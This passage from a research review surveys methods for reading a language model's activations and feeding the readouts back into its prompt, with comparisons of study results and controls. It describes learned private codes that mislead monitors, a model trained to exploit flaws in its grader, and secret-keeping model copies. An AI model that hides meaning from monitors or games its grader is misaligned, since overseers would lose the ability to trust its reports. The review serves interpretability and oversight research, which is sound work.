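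A live system could pass on only the descriptions that reconstruct the activation well. This would screen out descriptions of the wrong activation but do very little to reduce false details.

### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a code in which words don't have their usual meanings. If "mirror" came to stand for a lantern in the story (an invented example), the reconstructor would rebuild the activation correctly from a sentence that would mislead any other reader.

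Dingeto looked for codes in a synthetic setting, where fixed templates generate stories and marketplace scenes and the true content of every activation is known. Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. The reconstruction depended on certain words more often than those words were true, with gaps of 0.30 to 0.80 between the two rates. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. Dependence on the coded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, but dependence on true claims survived, whereas a reconstructor that was merely weaker should have lost both.

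The evidence from full-size NLAs is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and reconstruction quality fell only slightly. Denamganaï had a model from outside the pair rewrite descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so any shared convention seems to concern word order more than word choice. But 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of the distance, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones.

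The initial training on text summaries helps to keep NLA descriptions readable, but it does not rule out codes. Dingeto's toy pairs also started from correct descriptions and still developed codes. A code would be especially awkward in live feedback, because the working model never took part in the joint training and would take the word "mirror" literally.

### Making descriptions more accurate

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor now receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. A description like "east or west" now earns reward because, if the noisy copy leaves both east and north plausible, the description rules out north. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

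| Model | Released NLA | Rerun of the standard recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA lowered the rate by 8.5 to 17 points compared with the reruns, but most claims still lacked support. Its descriptions were about as useful for identifying properties of the text, but on two of the three models they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

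A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built an NLA for Qwen3-8B, extended to read activations from many layers and from earlier tokens. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored each description for accuracy. This score accounted for about half of the variation in reward. They call the resulting gain in claim accuracy substantial, but they plot it without giving a number.

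When the researchers applied the accuracy reward throughout training, false claims fell mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward for only a short part of training largely avoided this problem. The vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, although the NLA became somewhat less likely to report concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

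Two features of this remedy limit its use for live feedback. Opus 4.8 both gave the reward and measured claim accuracy afterwards, so part of the gain may reflect how that model judges claims. It was also told to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. Those are the claims that matter when a system returns readouts to a model, and they become more accurate only if accuracy about the text carries over to them.

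Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. It trains the model so that small linear predictors can read chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts in an accessible form. In the synthetic setting, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and the codes disappeared, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text. On Pythia-160M, a very small pretrained model, the NLA stated the facts correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, though it almost never did so on a control model.

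RECAP also allows descriptions to be checked against a probe that reads a chosen fact from the activation. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions to make them false while keeping the reconstruction score high, which removed about 87% of the usual reconstruction penalty for false claims. The probe still separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, against 0.51 on the control. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, and much of the appeal of an NLA is that it can report something nobody thought to ask about.

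### Lenses, features and oracles

No comparable false-claim rate exists for the J-lens's word lists. The best available judgement comes from *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher who wants to use the lens on Google's Gemini models. The reviewer is enthusiastic and replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to produce "many false positives", some from errors in the method and others from people misinterpreting it.

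The errors come partly from averaging over many prompts. The review describes this method as crude and likely to produce noisy directions, even for concepts the lens can detect. The lens will also miss concepts that have no token of their own, such as twenty-two in a model whose only number tokens are single digits.

In principle, the average also makes the lens depend on the text used to fit it. A direction that fits ordinary prose may fit computer code less well. The reviewer found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough, which suggests that the lens doesn't need much text but leaves open whether the kind of text matters.

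The choice of training text matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an auditing exercise in which agents investigate a model that Anthropic trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model and failed with one whose training text left out the documents about those flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE and an NLA on general text only. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's output did mention that idea, probably because the NLA started as a copy of the model and inherited some of its knowledge.

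Probes can also go out of date. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps of training, although the information was still in the activations. Realigning the old and new activations restored the probes every time and needed no labelled examples. A system that keeps training its model would have to repeat this regularly to avoid feeding back scores that are little better than chance.

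With activation oracles, the question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained simple oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a confident theory about memorable brand names.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will read can make it less accurate. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. They asked several oracles to name the word from the copies' activations. For copies trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different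 secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35% of the time. About half of the answers in that last group were not close in meaning to the secret word.

Probes could still detect the word inside the oracle. The failure arose in the later layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. One plausible reason is that a word present in every training activation doesn't help distinguish one training answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The effect was much smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, though these copies were harder for every oracle to read. In live feedback, this kind of failure would tend to hide anything that is always present in the model's activations, such as a standing bias.

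### True readouts that don't help

A readout can be accurate without being useful. According to the review of the J-lens paper, a model given the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves most of its stored information about him at once, including Chicago and basketball. If the question is which sport he plays, a readout of "Chicago" is accurate but irrelevant.

A true readout can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions mentioned deception at that answer but not at any token before it, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive the user. If a system had pasted "deception detected" into the prompt, the model might have dropped a correct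 answer.

The three problems need different fixes. Better training of the NLA could reduce false readouts, but it wouldn't make "Chicago" relevant. Someone has to select readouts with the task in mind and word them without implying more than the evidence supports.

Anthropic's CHIVE evaluation gives an idea of how much irrelevance matters. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of a model, such as an odd coding mistake. An agent then edited the prompt, sampled new responses and recorded whether the behaviour changed. This produced thousands of investigations with measured outcomes. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of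 the predictors with these tools did better than a predictor with only the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictor.

The predictors did use the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In one case, a function had misleading parameter names, and the NLA described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum. This helped the predictor identify the names as the cause of the mistake. Other outputs left out the relevant information or were misleading. Most outputs mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost none stated that one caused the other.

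Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that auditors often use the tools for more elaborate ones, where the internal evidence may be clearer. They add that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for the more elaborate ones.

This result partly applies to a model that receives its own readouts. The model has already read its prompt, so a readout that repeats the prompt should help it as little as it helped the predictor. But the predictor was explaining another model's finished answer, and a model correcting an answer in progress doesn't always need an explanation. A warning such as "this step is probably wrong" could be enough. CHIVE also compares real readouts only with no readouts, not with a placebo. The tool outputs often ran to thousands of tokens, and their length may have distracted the predictor enough to cancel a benefit from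 their content. Giving some predictors tool outputs from unrelated cases as a placebo would test that.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments is closer to actual feedback and had a better result. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the historical period of a book or the age of a blogger. The model saw either the text itself or a set of NLA descriptions of its own activations from reading that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues were in the text, but Qwen had trouble using them to answer. No condition included both the text and the descriptions, which a model receiving live feedback would have.

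## Experiments that paste a signal into the prompt

The simplest way to feed a readout back to a model is to paste it into the context next to the question. No published experiment appears to have done this with a lens, probe, SAE or NLA readout of the model's own activations and compared the answers with those the model gives after a false or shuffled readout. Bazzani and Mossing came close when they gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of its own activations, but the descriptions replaced the text, and they did not test scrambled descriptions for comparison.

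The evidence is therefore indirect. Some experiments paste in cruder internal signals, such as a record of which sentences the model attended to. Others paste in feedback from outside the model, such as the results of running a program, but use controls that a readout experiment would also need.

### Highlights from the model's own attention

*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It studies question answering on passages where a few useful sentences sit among many irrelevant ones. It uses the model's attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Even when the model answered wrongly, its deeper layers gave much more attention to the sentences containing the evidence than to the rest of the passage, so in some sense it had found the evidence but not used it.

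To feed this back, Liu and colleagues first have the model read the passage and the question and produce a single token. A program averages the attention on each sentence across its tokens, all the attention heads and the last half of the layers. It selects every sentence that scores at least half as much as the top one, puts a marker before and after each, and asks the question again with a note that the markers show important evidence. This is a readout only in a loose sense, because attention weights show which text a model attends to, not what it represents. But it comes from the model's internals, and the model gets it back as text.

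The table averages the results over four sets of questions. The figures are percentages of answers that matched the reference answer.

| Model | Plain prompt | Whole passage marked | Sentences the model copied out | Sentences with the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.0 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 72.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
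| Mistral 12B | 59.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Marking the whole passage is a rough placebo, because the model gets the markers and the extra note but no information about which sentences matter. It changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.2 points. Marking only the sentences with the most attention added a further 1 to 4.6 points, so most of the gain seems to come from which sentences are marked rather than from the markers themselves.

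The placebo isn't matched very well, though, because it marks every sentence instead of three, and a model may sensibly ignore markers that are everywhere. The main comparison lacks two useful controls. Marking the same number of random sentences would be fairer, and marking the sentences that received the least attention would show how much damage a false highlight does.

Some of the benefit may also come from how the models phrase their answers. On one question set, the highlights probably made Mistral 7B's answers shorter as well as more often right. Its share of matching answers rose only from 70.4 to 74.3, while a second score, which penalises extra words, rose from 45.6 to 61.6.

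The column for copied-out sentences partly tests whether the internals matter. Liu and colleagues asked the model to find and copy out the evidence itself, then marked what it copied. This worked less well than attention-based marking on every model, and on three of the six it did no better than the plain prompt. So attention was a better guide to the evidence than the model's own written selection, but it may not be better than an outside tool. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) trains a system to choose the highlights for a model whose weights stay fixed, and reports gains on four tasks, including one of the question sets that Liu and colleagues used. The gains were largest on long, noisy shopping histories with little relevant evidence.

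### Keywords from the model itself or from another model

Older work allows a more direct check on whether it matters that a signal comes from the model's own internals. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (2023) identified the words in an example that mattered most to small models' predictions, pasted those words into the prompts of larger models, and reported improvements of 10 to 25%. *Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) instead computed the keywords on the same model that read them.

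The prompts contain a few solved examples. In each one, a sentence between the question and the answer lists the keywords that were important for predicting that answer. One way to find these keywords is DeepLift, which works backwards from an answer and gives each input word a share of the credit. The keywords describe how the model processed the solved examples, so they are feedback on earlier cases rather than on the new question.

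Bhan and colleagues also ran the older method on the same solved examples, using DeepLift keywords from BERT, a much smaller model that they had trained for each task. On the three larger test sets, the average accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models was 60.3% with no keywords, 64.0% with BERT's keywords and 64.4% with their own. (The other two sets appear, from their scores, to have fewer than 40 questions each, so their results are noisy.) Across all 20 comparisons, a model's own keywords gave higher accuracy than BERT's in 11, lower accuracy in 8 and the same accuracy in one.

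BERT's keywords may be good clues to the answer, so they are not a true placebo. The prompts also told the models to write out a rationale before answering, which could explain some of the gain. The comparison does suggest that keywords helped about equally whichever model they came from. A test with scrambled keywords would show how much the choice of words mattered.

### Injected confidence figures

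A probe score would reach the model as a number, such as "error probability 0.83". In the closest experiment on how a model treats such numbers, Cataneo (2026, *Resisting Correction*) gave a model a confidence figure from outside and then asked for its own confidence.

The model was Llama-3.2-3B, in two versions. The base version had learned only to continue text. The instruct version had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each version answered 500 school mathematics problems, received a low (25%), medium or high (95%) figure, and reported how confident it was. The four prompt styles were a command ("You MUST report X%"), a request to explain the figure before reporting it, an instruction to choose the lower of two values, and the ordinary question "How confident are you?".

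The table covers cases where the figure was below 50%. The rank correlation is 1 when higher figures always go with higher reports, and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Version and prompt style | Average figure given | Average confidence reported | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, command | 27% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Base, explain first | 27% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Base, choose the lower | 27% | 90% | 0.02 |
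| Instruct, command | 25% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Instruct, choose the lower | 25% | 25% | 0.95 |
| Instruct, explain first | 25% | 42% | 0.53 |
| Instruct, ordinary question | 25% | 65% | 0.04 |

Both versions repeated the figure when told to. The instruct version's reports strayed from the figure when it had to explain first, and were almost unrelated to it in ordinary conversation.

Cataneo blames RLHF for this resistance, but the numbers give that only weak support. They include no result for the base version on the ordinary question, although the caption of a chart describes it as compliant there. And when told to choose the lower value, the base version ignored the figure while the instruct version followed it, which is the reverse of what the explanation predicts. (A base model may simply not have understood the instruction.)

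It is also unclear how thoroughly the instruct version ignored the figure in conversation, because Cataneo does not report the confidence it gives without a figure. If that would have been 90%, then 65% is a large response. The low correlation covers only figures below 50%, so it doesn't rule out a difference between the reports after 25% and after 95%. If we treat the figure as a readout, the experiment lacks both a condition without a readout and a comparison between true and false readouts.

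Cataneo chose the figures without regard to whether the answers were correct, so compliance doesn't measure accuracy. A model that repeated 25% complied equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. The experiment measured only the confidence the model reported, so it doesn't show whether the figure made the model reconsider its answer, which is what matters for correction.

Cataneo tested one internal signal on the base version, the probability of the model's top token. Across 2,000 problems, its correlation with correctness was 0.035, which explains about 0.1% of the variation. Cataneo concludes that models of this size need outside supervision, but the test covered only one number from the model's output, and the model's activations may hold much more information. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a linear probe on the activations just after an answer predicted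 whether the model would change that answer with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.901 for a combination of behavioural signals. The probe also helped to predict which errors the model could correct, where the behavioural signals failed. That would help in deciding when to send feedback, since flagging an error the model can't fix achieves nothing.

A model's stated confidence may also be a poor measure of the effects of feedback. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied models working from corrupted intermediate results. Their internal states clearly signaled the corruption, but their stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. If that holds more widely, a model could use a warning in its answer and still report 65%, or repeat "25%" and change nothing else.

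The obvious next experiment would replace the arbitrary figures with real probe scores and measure accuracy. It would need a control score computed only from visible features of the question. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, they found that four such features, including the question's length and number of premises, predicted correctness on new kinds of problem better than any probe they applied before the answer. A score from such a probe might therefore give the model little information beyond the question's length. Comparing real scores with shuffled ones would not reveal this, because shuffling also destroys the information about difficulty.

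### A matched placebo in code repair

Studies of ordinary feedback have better controls, and code suits them because running a program shows whether it works. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on two standard sets of Python problems. The study looked only at the 290 hard cases, which were pairs of a model and a problem where all eight of the model's earlier attempts had failed the visible tests.

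Every condition allowed four new attempts. The model saw one of the following:

- its own failing program and a request to fix it;
- facts from running the program on the visible tests;
- the failing program together with those facts;
- the failing program together with generic bullet points, as a placebo;
- only the original problem, so that it started afresh (İşcan calls this blind resampling).

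A repair counted only if the new program also passed a set of hidden tests.

Adding the facts to the failing program led to 26 repairs, 15 more than adding the placebo, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The reported differences imply 11 repairs with the placebo and 8 with the failing program alone. The content effect was therefore 15 in 290, or about 5 percentage points.

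But starting afresh also led to 26 repairs. If that is the condition without feedback, the format effect was −15 repairs, which exactly cancelled the content effect. Seeing a failed program made these models much worse at writing a good one, and the facts only made up for that loss. İşcan notes that a tie in one sample doesn't prove the two methods equivalent. Still, in this sample the feedback gave no net gain over starting afresh, even though its content was true and had a measurable effect.

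The placebo kept the failing program, the repair instruction, the template and the number of bullet points the same. It did not match the exact length, the vocabulary, or the amount of numerical detail and literal input and output. The facts might therefore have helped partly by putting concrete values in the prompt, which İşcan does not rule out.

Other results in the project make the content effect look fragile. The effect reversed in a small separate sample. In six later experiments, the two most promising kinds of content, a nearly correct program and a trace of the program running, did no better than a placebo of the same shape. In an earlier stage of the project, a full procedure for criticising code did no better than a version that kept only its labels. A readout with a heading like "Internal monitor" and a list of scores also has a lot of this kind of structure, which might help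 or harm regardless of what the scores are.

### Naming a mistake can repeat it

In code repair, the failing program itself did the harm. *Feedback That Backfires* measures a similar effect much more precisely in tool calls, the short structured commands a model uses to make another program do something. When a call fails, most systems add the call and the error message to the model's context and let the model continue. The study measures how likely the model is to write the same call again, in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

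It measures changes in likelihood in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities. An increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The study splits the total increase into two terms by also trying a neutral reply, which acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked:

surface-form term = log p(call | call and neutral reply) − log p(call | no attempt yet)

semantic term = log p(call | call and error message) − log p(call | call and neutral reply)

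The neutral reply acts as the placebo. The goal, the earlier steps and the failed call stay the same, and only the reply after the call changes. If the error message worked as intended, the semantic term would be strongly negative and would outweigh any increase from the surface form.

Recording a failure made the failed call more likely by an average of 17.38 nats, or about 1.03 nats per token. The surface form accounted for 83% of the effect, which would be roughly 14 nats for having the call in the context and 3 for the error message, although the split varied a lot between models and tasks. The error message slightly raised the chance of a repeat on tool calls, probably because it named the tool and the argument again, but slightly lowered it when the models repaired programs. This suggests the models took in some of the message's meaning, but their tendency to copy was much stronger.

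An effect measured in nats over a whole call can look larger than it is in practice. When the models chose among four candidate calls, their probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When they wrote the most likely token at each step, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

The remedies that worked kept the model from copying the failed call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, and blocking the exact string during generation acts on the same cause. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, because it returned the model to the same context that had led to the mistake.

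The wording of a warning based on a readout therefore matters. Suppose a system detects "ant" in a model's activations on the question about the animal that spins webs, and pastes in "the model is representing 'ant', which may be wrong". The warning is true, but it puts "ant" in the context once more. A message like "the animal identified in the first step may be wrong" avoids the word and keeps most of the useful content. A J-lens readout, unlike a probe score, consists entirely of words the model could copy, so an effect of copying could be mistaken for an effect of the readout's content.

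The effect may not be the same size for lens words. A tool call is a string of about 17 tokens that the model has just written, while a lens word is a single token in a message from outside the model. The surface-form term also shrank as the models got larger.

### Answers that the grader could not read

Even a real improvement in scores after feedback may not come from better answers. Chen and colleagues, who found that most of Qwen3.5-9B's apparent gain from revision came from answers the grading program had failed to find the first time, tested how general the problem is. They had models revise every answer without any outside feedback, in 29 combinations of model and task, and divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

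total change = content margin + format recovery − format loss

The content margin counts only cases where the grader could read both the first answer and the revised one. Format recovery is the share of questions where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one was readable and right. Format loss is the share where revision replaced a readable, right answer with an unreadable one.

In an invented example, 30 of the first answers to 200 questions run out of space before the final line. After revision, 20 of these 30 state the right answer. Among the other 170, revision corrects 4 wrong answers and makes 3 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by 10.5 points, but the content margin is only half a point.

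Among the 12 combinations where unreadable answers were reasonably common, the format parts were generally larger than the content margin and could go in either direction. With prompts that tended to cut answers short, the revised answers were the ones that often went unfinished, so revision seemed to do harm. After Chen and colleagues repaired the prompts, the remaining failures were mostly in the first answers, so revision seemed to help. The content margin stayed small throughout.

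Across 14 combinations, forcing the models' existing reasoning to end in a readable answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content margin. This control is imperfect because forcing an answer is itself a new request and may change the model's answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. In all five combinations the content margin was exactly zero, even though accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points. These tests were too small to rule out a modest real effect. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, really did change their answers, often for the worse.

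The content margin includes every real change of answer, even changes a placebo could cause, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a readout's content. To isolate that effect, an experiment would have to compare a true readout with a placebo, then check that the difference remains among answers the grader can read in both conditions. A placebo alone may not be enough, because a confusing, irrelevant message could lead to longer responses that run out of space more often, which would make the true readout look better than it is.

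### From test results to internal states

It's hard to know how far these results apply to real readouts. The clearest evidence about placebos and copying comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Larger models may use the content better and copy less, as the shrinking surface-form term suggests. The attention experiments did find some benefit at every size up to 70 billion parameters.

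Ordinary feedback, such as a failed test, is also more reliable than a readout. The feedback in İşcan's experiment reported real test failures, so his result shows what accurate feedback can do under those conditions. The source text contradicted or did not support most of the claims in the released NLAs' descriptions. Feedback of that quality would probably have a smaller content effect, and it would still have any harmful effects of pasting a message into the prompt.

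These experiments also leave open how much a model would rely on a readout. Unlike an error message, which describes an event outside the model, a readout makes a claim about the model's own processing. None of the code or tool-call experiments included such a claim, and Cataneo's figures described confidence without presenting it as a measurement of the model's activations.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) provides some evidence on how models treat false statements about the outside world. It uses the Jacobian lens to count how often words related to falsehood appear among a model's internal readouts after the model reads such a statement. These words appear in an ordinary model, which suggests that it registers the statement as false, but they don't appear in the same way in a version trained to accept facts from its prompt. Most measurements used text written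 by the trained version, which might have been unusual input for the ordinary one, but the results were similar when both models read only the prompt.

An ordinary model can use what it has learned about the world to reject a false claim about the world, but it has no comparable knowledge of what its own middle layers were just doing. If the question is about an animal that spins webs, the model can reject a false readout of "ant" because ants don't spin webs. But nothing in the question contradicts a false readout of "error probability 0.83". The model could check that number only by solving the problem again or by drawing on some access to its own internal state.

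## Experiments that show a model a running score of its activations

Neurofeedback experiments test how much access a model has to its own internal state. Researchers give the model scores computed from its own activations and ask it to predict the next score or to change it. The technique comes from neuroscience, where a person typically looks at frightening pictures while a computer converts their brain activity into a single fear score and displays it. The person tries to lower the score using any mental strategy, such as imagining that a spider in the picture is friendly.

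### From an activation to a label

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the technique to language models. For each sentence in a conversation, a program takes the model's activations at one layer, averages them over the sentence's tokens and compares the average with a fixed direction w:

score = w · (average activation)

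The sentence gets the label 1 if its score is above the median for that direction, and 0 if it is below.

As an invented example, suppose activations have two numbers rather than several thousand, and w is (0.6, 0.8). If the average activation for the sentence "I returned the lost wallet" is (3, 2), the sentence's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. The median of the four scores below is 1.4.

| Sentence | Average activation | Score | Label |
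|---|---|---|---|
| I returned the lost wallet | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 1 |
| I kept the lost wallet | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0 |
| I visited my sick aunt | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1 |
| I lied to my sick aunt | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

The model receives the sentences and labels, but not the activations, the direction or the scores. In the reporting task, it gets a new sentence, such as "I shared my lunch", and has to predict the label. If the average activation is (1, 2), the score is 2.2 and the correct label is 1.

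In the control task, the model is instructed to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit version, the model writes a new sentence. In the implicit version, the program inserts a sentence from the data set as though the model had written it. The activations for an inserted sentence can still depend on which label the model was told to imitate, because attention carries information from the instruction to the sentence's tokens.

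Li and colleagues measure control with Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores under the two instructions divided by the typical spread of scores within each instruction. Suppose the model scores 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 when it imitates label 1, and 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 when it imitates label 0. The averages differ by 1.0 and each set has a standard deviation of 0.5, so d is 2.

### What made scores easier to predict or move

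The experiments used seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used 600 short first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour to find directions in the models' activations, and another 600 for the tests. One direction came from a linear probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked from most variance to least. Most of the components had little to do with morality.

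Three things affected the results:

- **Number of examples.** Predictions became more accurate as the model saw more labelled sentences. Control also increased with the number of examples, which went up to 256.
- **Meaning.** The morality direction was the easiest to predict and to move, and the models learned to predict it quickly.
- **Variance.** Among the principal components, those that explained more variance were easier to predict and to move than those that explained little.

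Even so, the models' predictions were much less accurate than those of a classifier with full access to the activations, so the models left much of the available information unused.

Control was strongest when the model wrote its own sentences. It was much weaker with inserted sentences, and close to zero in the early layers. Control generally increased with depth and model size. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes pushed the morality score beyond its usual range when it wrote the sentences.

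Control was also imprecise. Li and colleagues compared how far a prompt moved its target direction with how far it moved other directions on average. The target moved more than the others for components 1 to 32 but less for components 128 to 512, so they estimate that the model can control somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions. But even the early components usually moved less when a prompt targeted them than when it targeted something else. This looks more like a broad change in what the model was writing than control of a particular internal quantity.

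### What the visible text gives away

In the table, good deeds are labeled 1 and bad deeds 0, so anyone could predict the label for "I shared my lunch" from the text alone, even though the labels come from activations.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue that models in the earlier experiments could have simply continued a pattern in the examples and written something kind, without using information about their own activations. Only using that information would require privileged access, meaning information about a model's own state that an observer of the same text lacks. They cite a similar problem with models that report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model tended to report a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and another model could guess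 the temperature from the text equally well.

Aoki and colleagues say the same objection applies to inserted sentences. A model that has seen the examples may plan to write something kind, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations when the program inserts a different sentence. Li and colleagues do not claim that neurofeedback reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the objection in two ways. They first trained the probe on randomly shuffled morality labels. The resulting direction still gave every sentence a definite label, but one unrelated to morality. A model with good access to its own activations could still have learned to predict these labels, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen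 model.

Shuffling the labels may have removed more than the direction's meaning. A direction fitted to random labels probably also explains little of the variance in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found that such directions are hard to predict. The drop in accuracy shows that the original success depended on something specific to the morality direction, but not that only its meaning mattered.

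The other test avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the principal-component labels using only the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. The classifier had access to the words in a sentence but to nothing the model had computed from them. With the same number of examples, it matched or outperformed the model's own predictions. The model may still have used different information, but its accuracy isn't evidence of privileged access if a simple classifier can do as well from the words alone.

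### Changing the state but not the text

Another way to separate the two explanations is to change a model's internal state while leaving the text alone. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, before Singh and colleagues published their criticism.

Their experiment uses questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. To measure how strongly the model represents "Paris", the researchers take activations from its reasoning and insert each one into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They define the strength of the belief as the share of activations for which the continuation mentions Paris.

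The researchers grouped these strengths into low, medium and high. They showed each model 30 questions with labels described only as a "brain activation" score, then had it predict the labels for new questions. Chance accuracy was 33%. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B reached 42 to 48% and Llama-3.3-70B reached 46 to 54%. On sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Gemma reached 39 to 43%, but Llama was barely above chance.

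The researchers then injected an activation that encoded the false answer while the model read the question. On factual questions, Gemma predicted a high strength for the false answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and for the true answer in 23%, down from 35%. Llama's predictions also shifted on factual questions, but not on the pronoun sentences. Since the text had not changed, the predictions must depend partly on the model's activations.

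Singh and colleagues dispute that this shows monitoring. They trained classifiers on only the names from the prompt, such as "France" and "New York", with no sign that the two conflicted. The table gives accuracy on factual questions.

| Model and belief | Model's predictions | Classifier that sees two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
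| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they learned from a balanced selection of up to 450 examples while the models saw only 30. But it shows that the names contain enough information to reach this accuracy, perhaps because belief strength depends on how common a name is.

If the model also estimates the label from the names, injecting a different name would change its estimate. Similarly, writing "ant" into the activations of a model working on the web-spinning question could change its answer from 8 to 6, but that wouldn't show that the model was monitoring its own thoughts. All of a model's computation uses activations, so a change in the output after an injection doesn't show that the output is about those activations.

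For live feedback, how a model produces predictions about its internal state may matter less than how accurate they are. A model whose predictions were accurate enough could use them to spot a false readout. But a model that picks the right one of three labels about half the time would often reject true readouts and accept false ones.

### An unusual state or an unusual prompt

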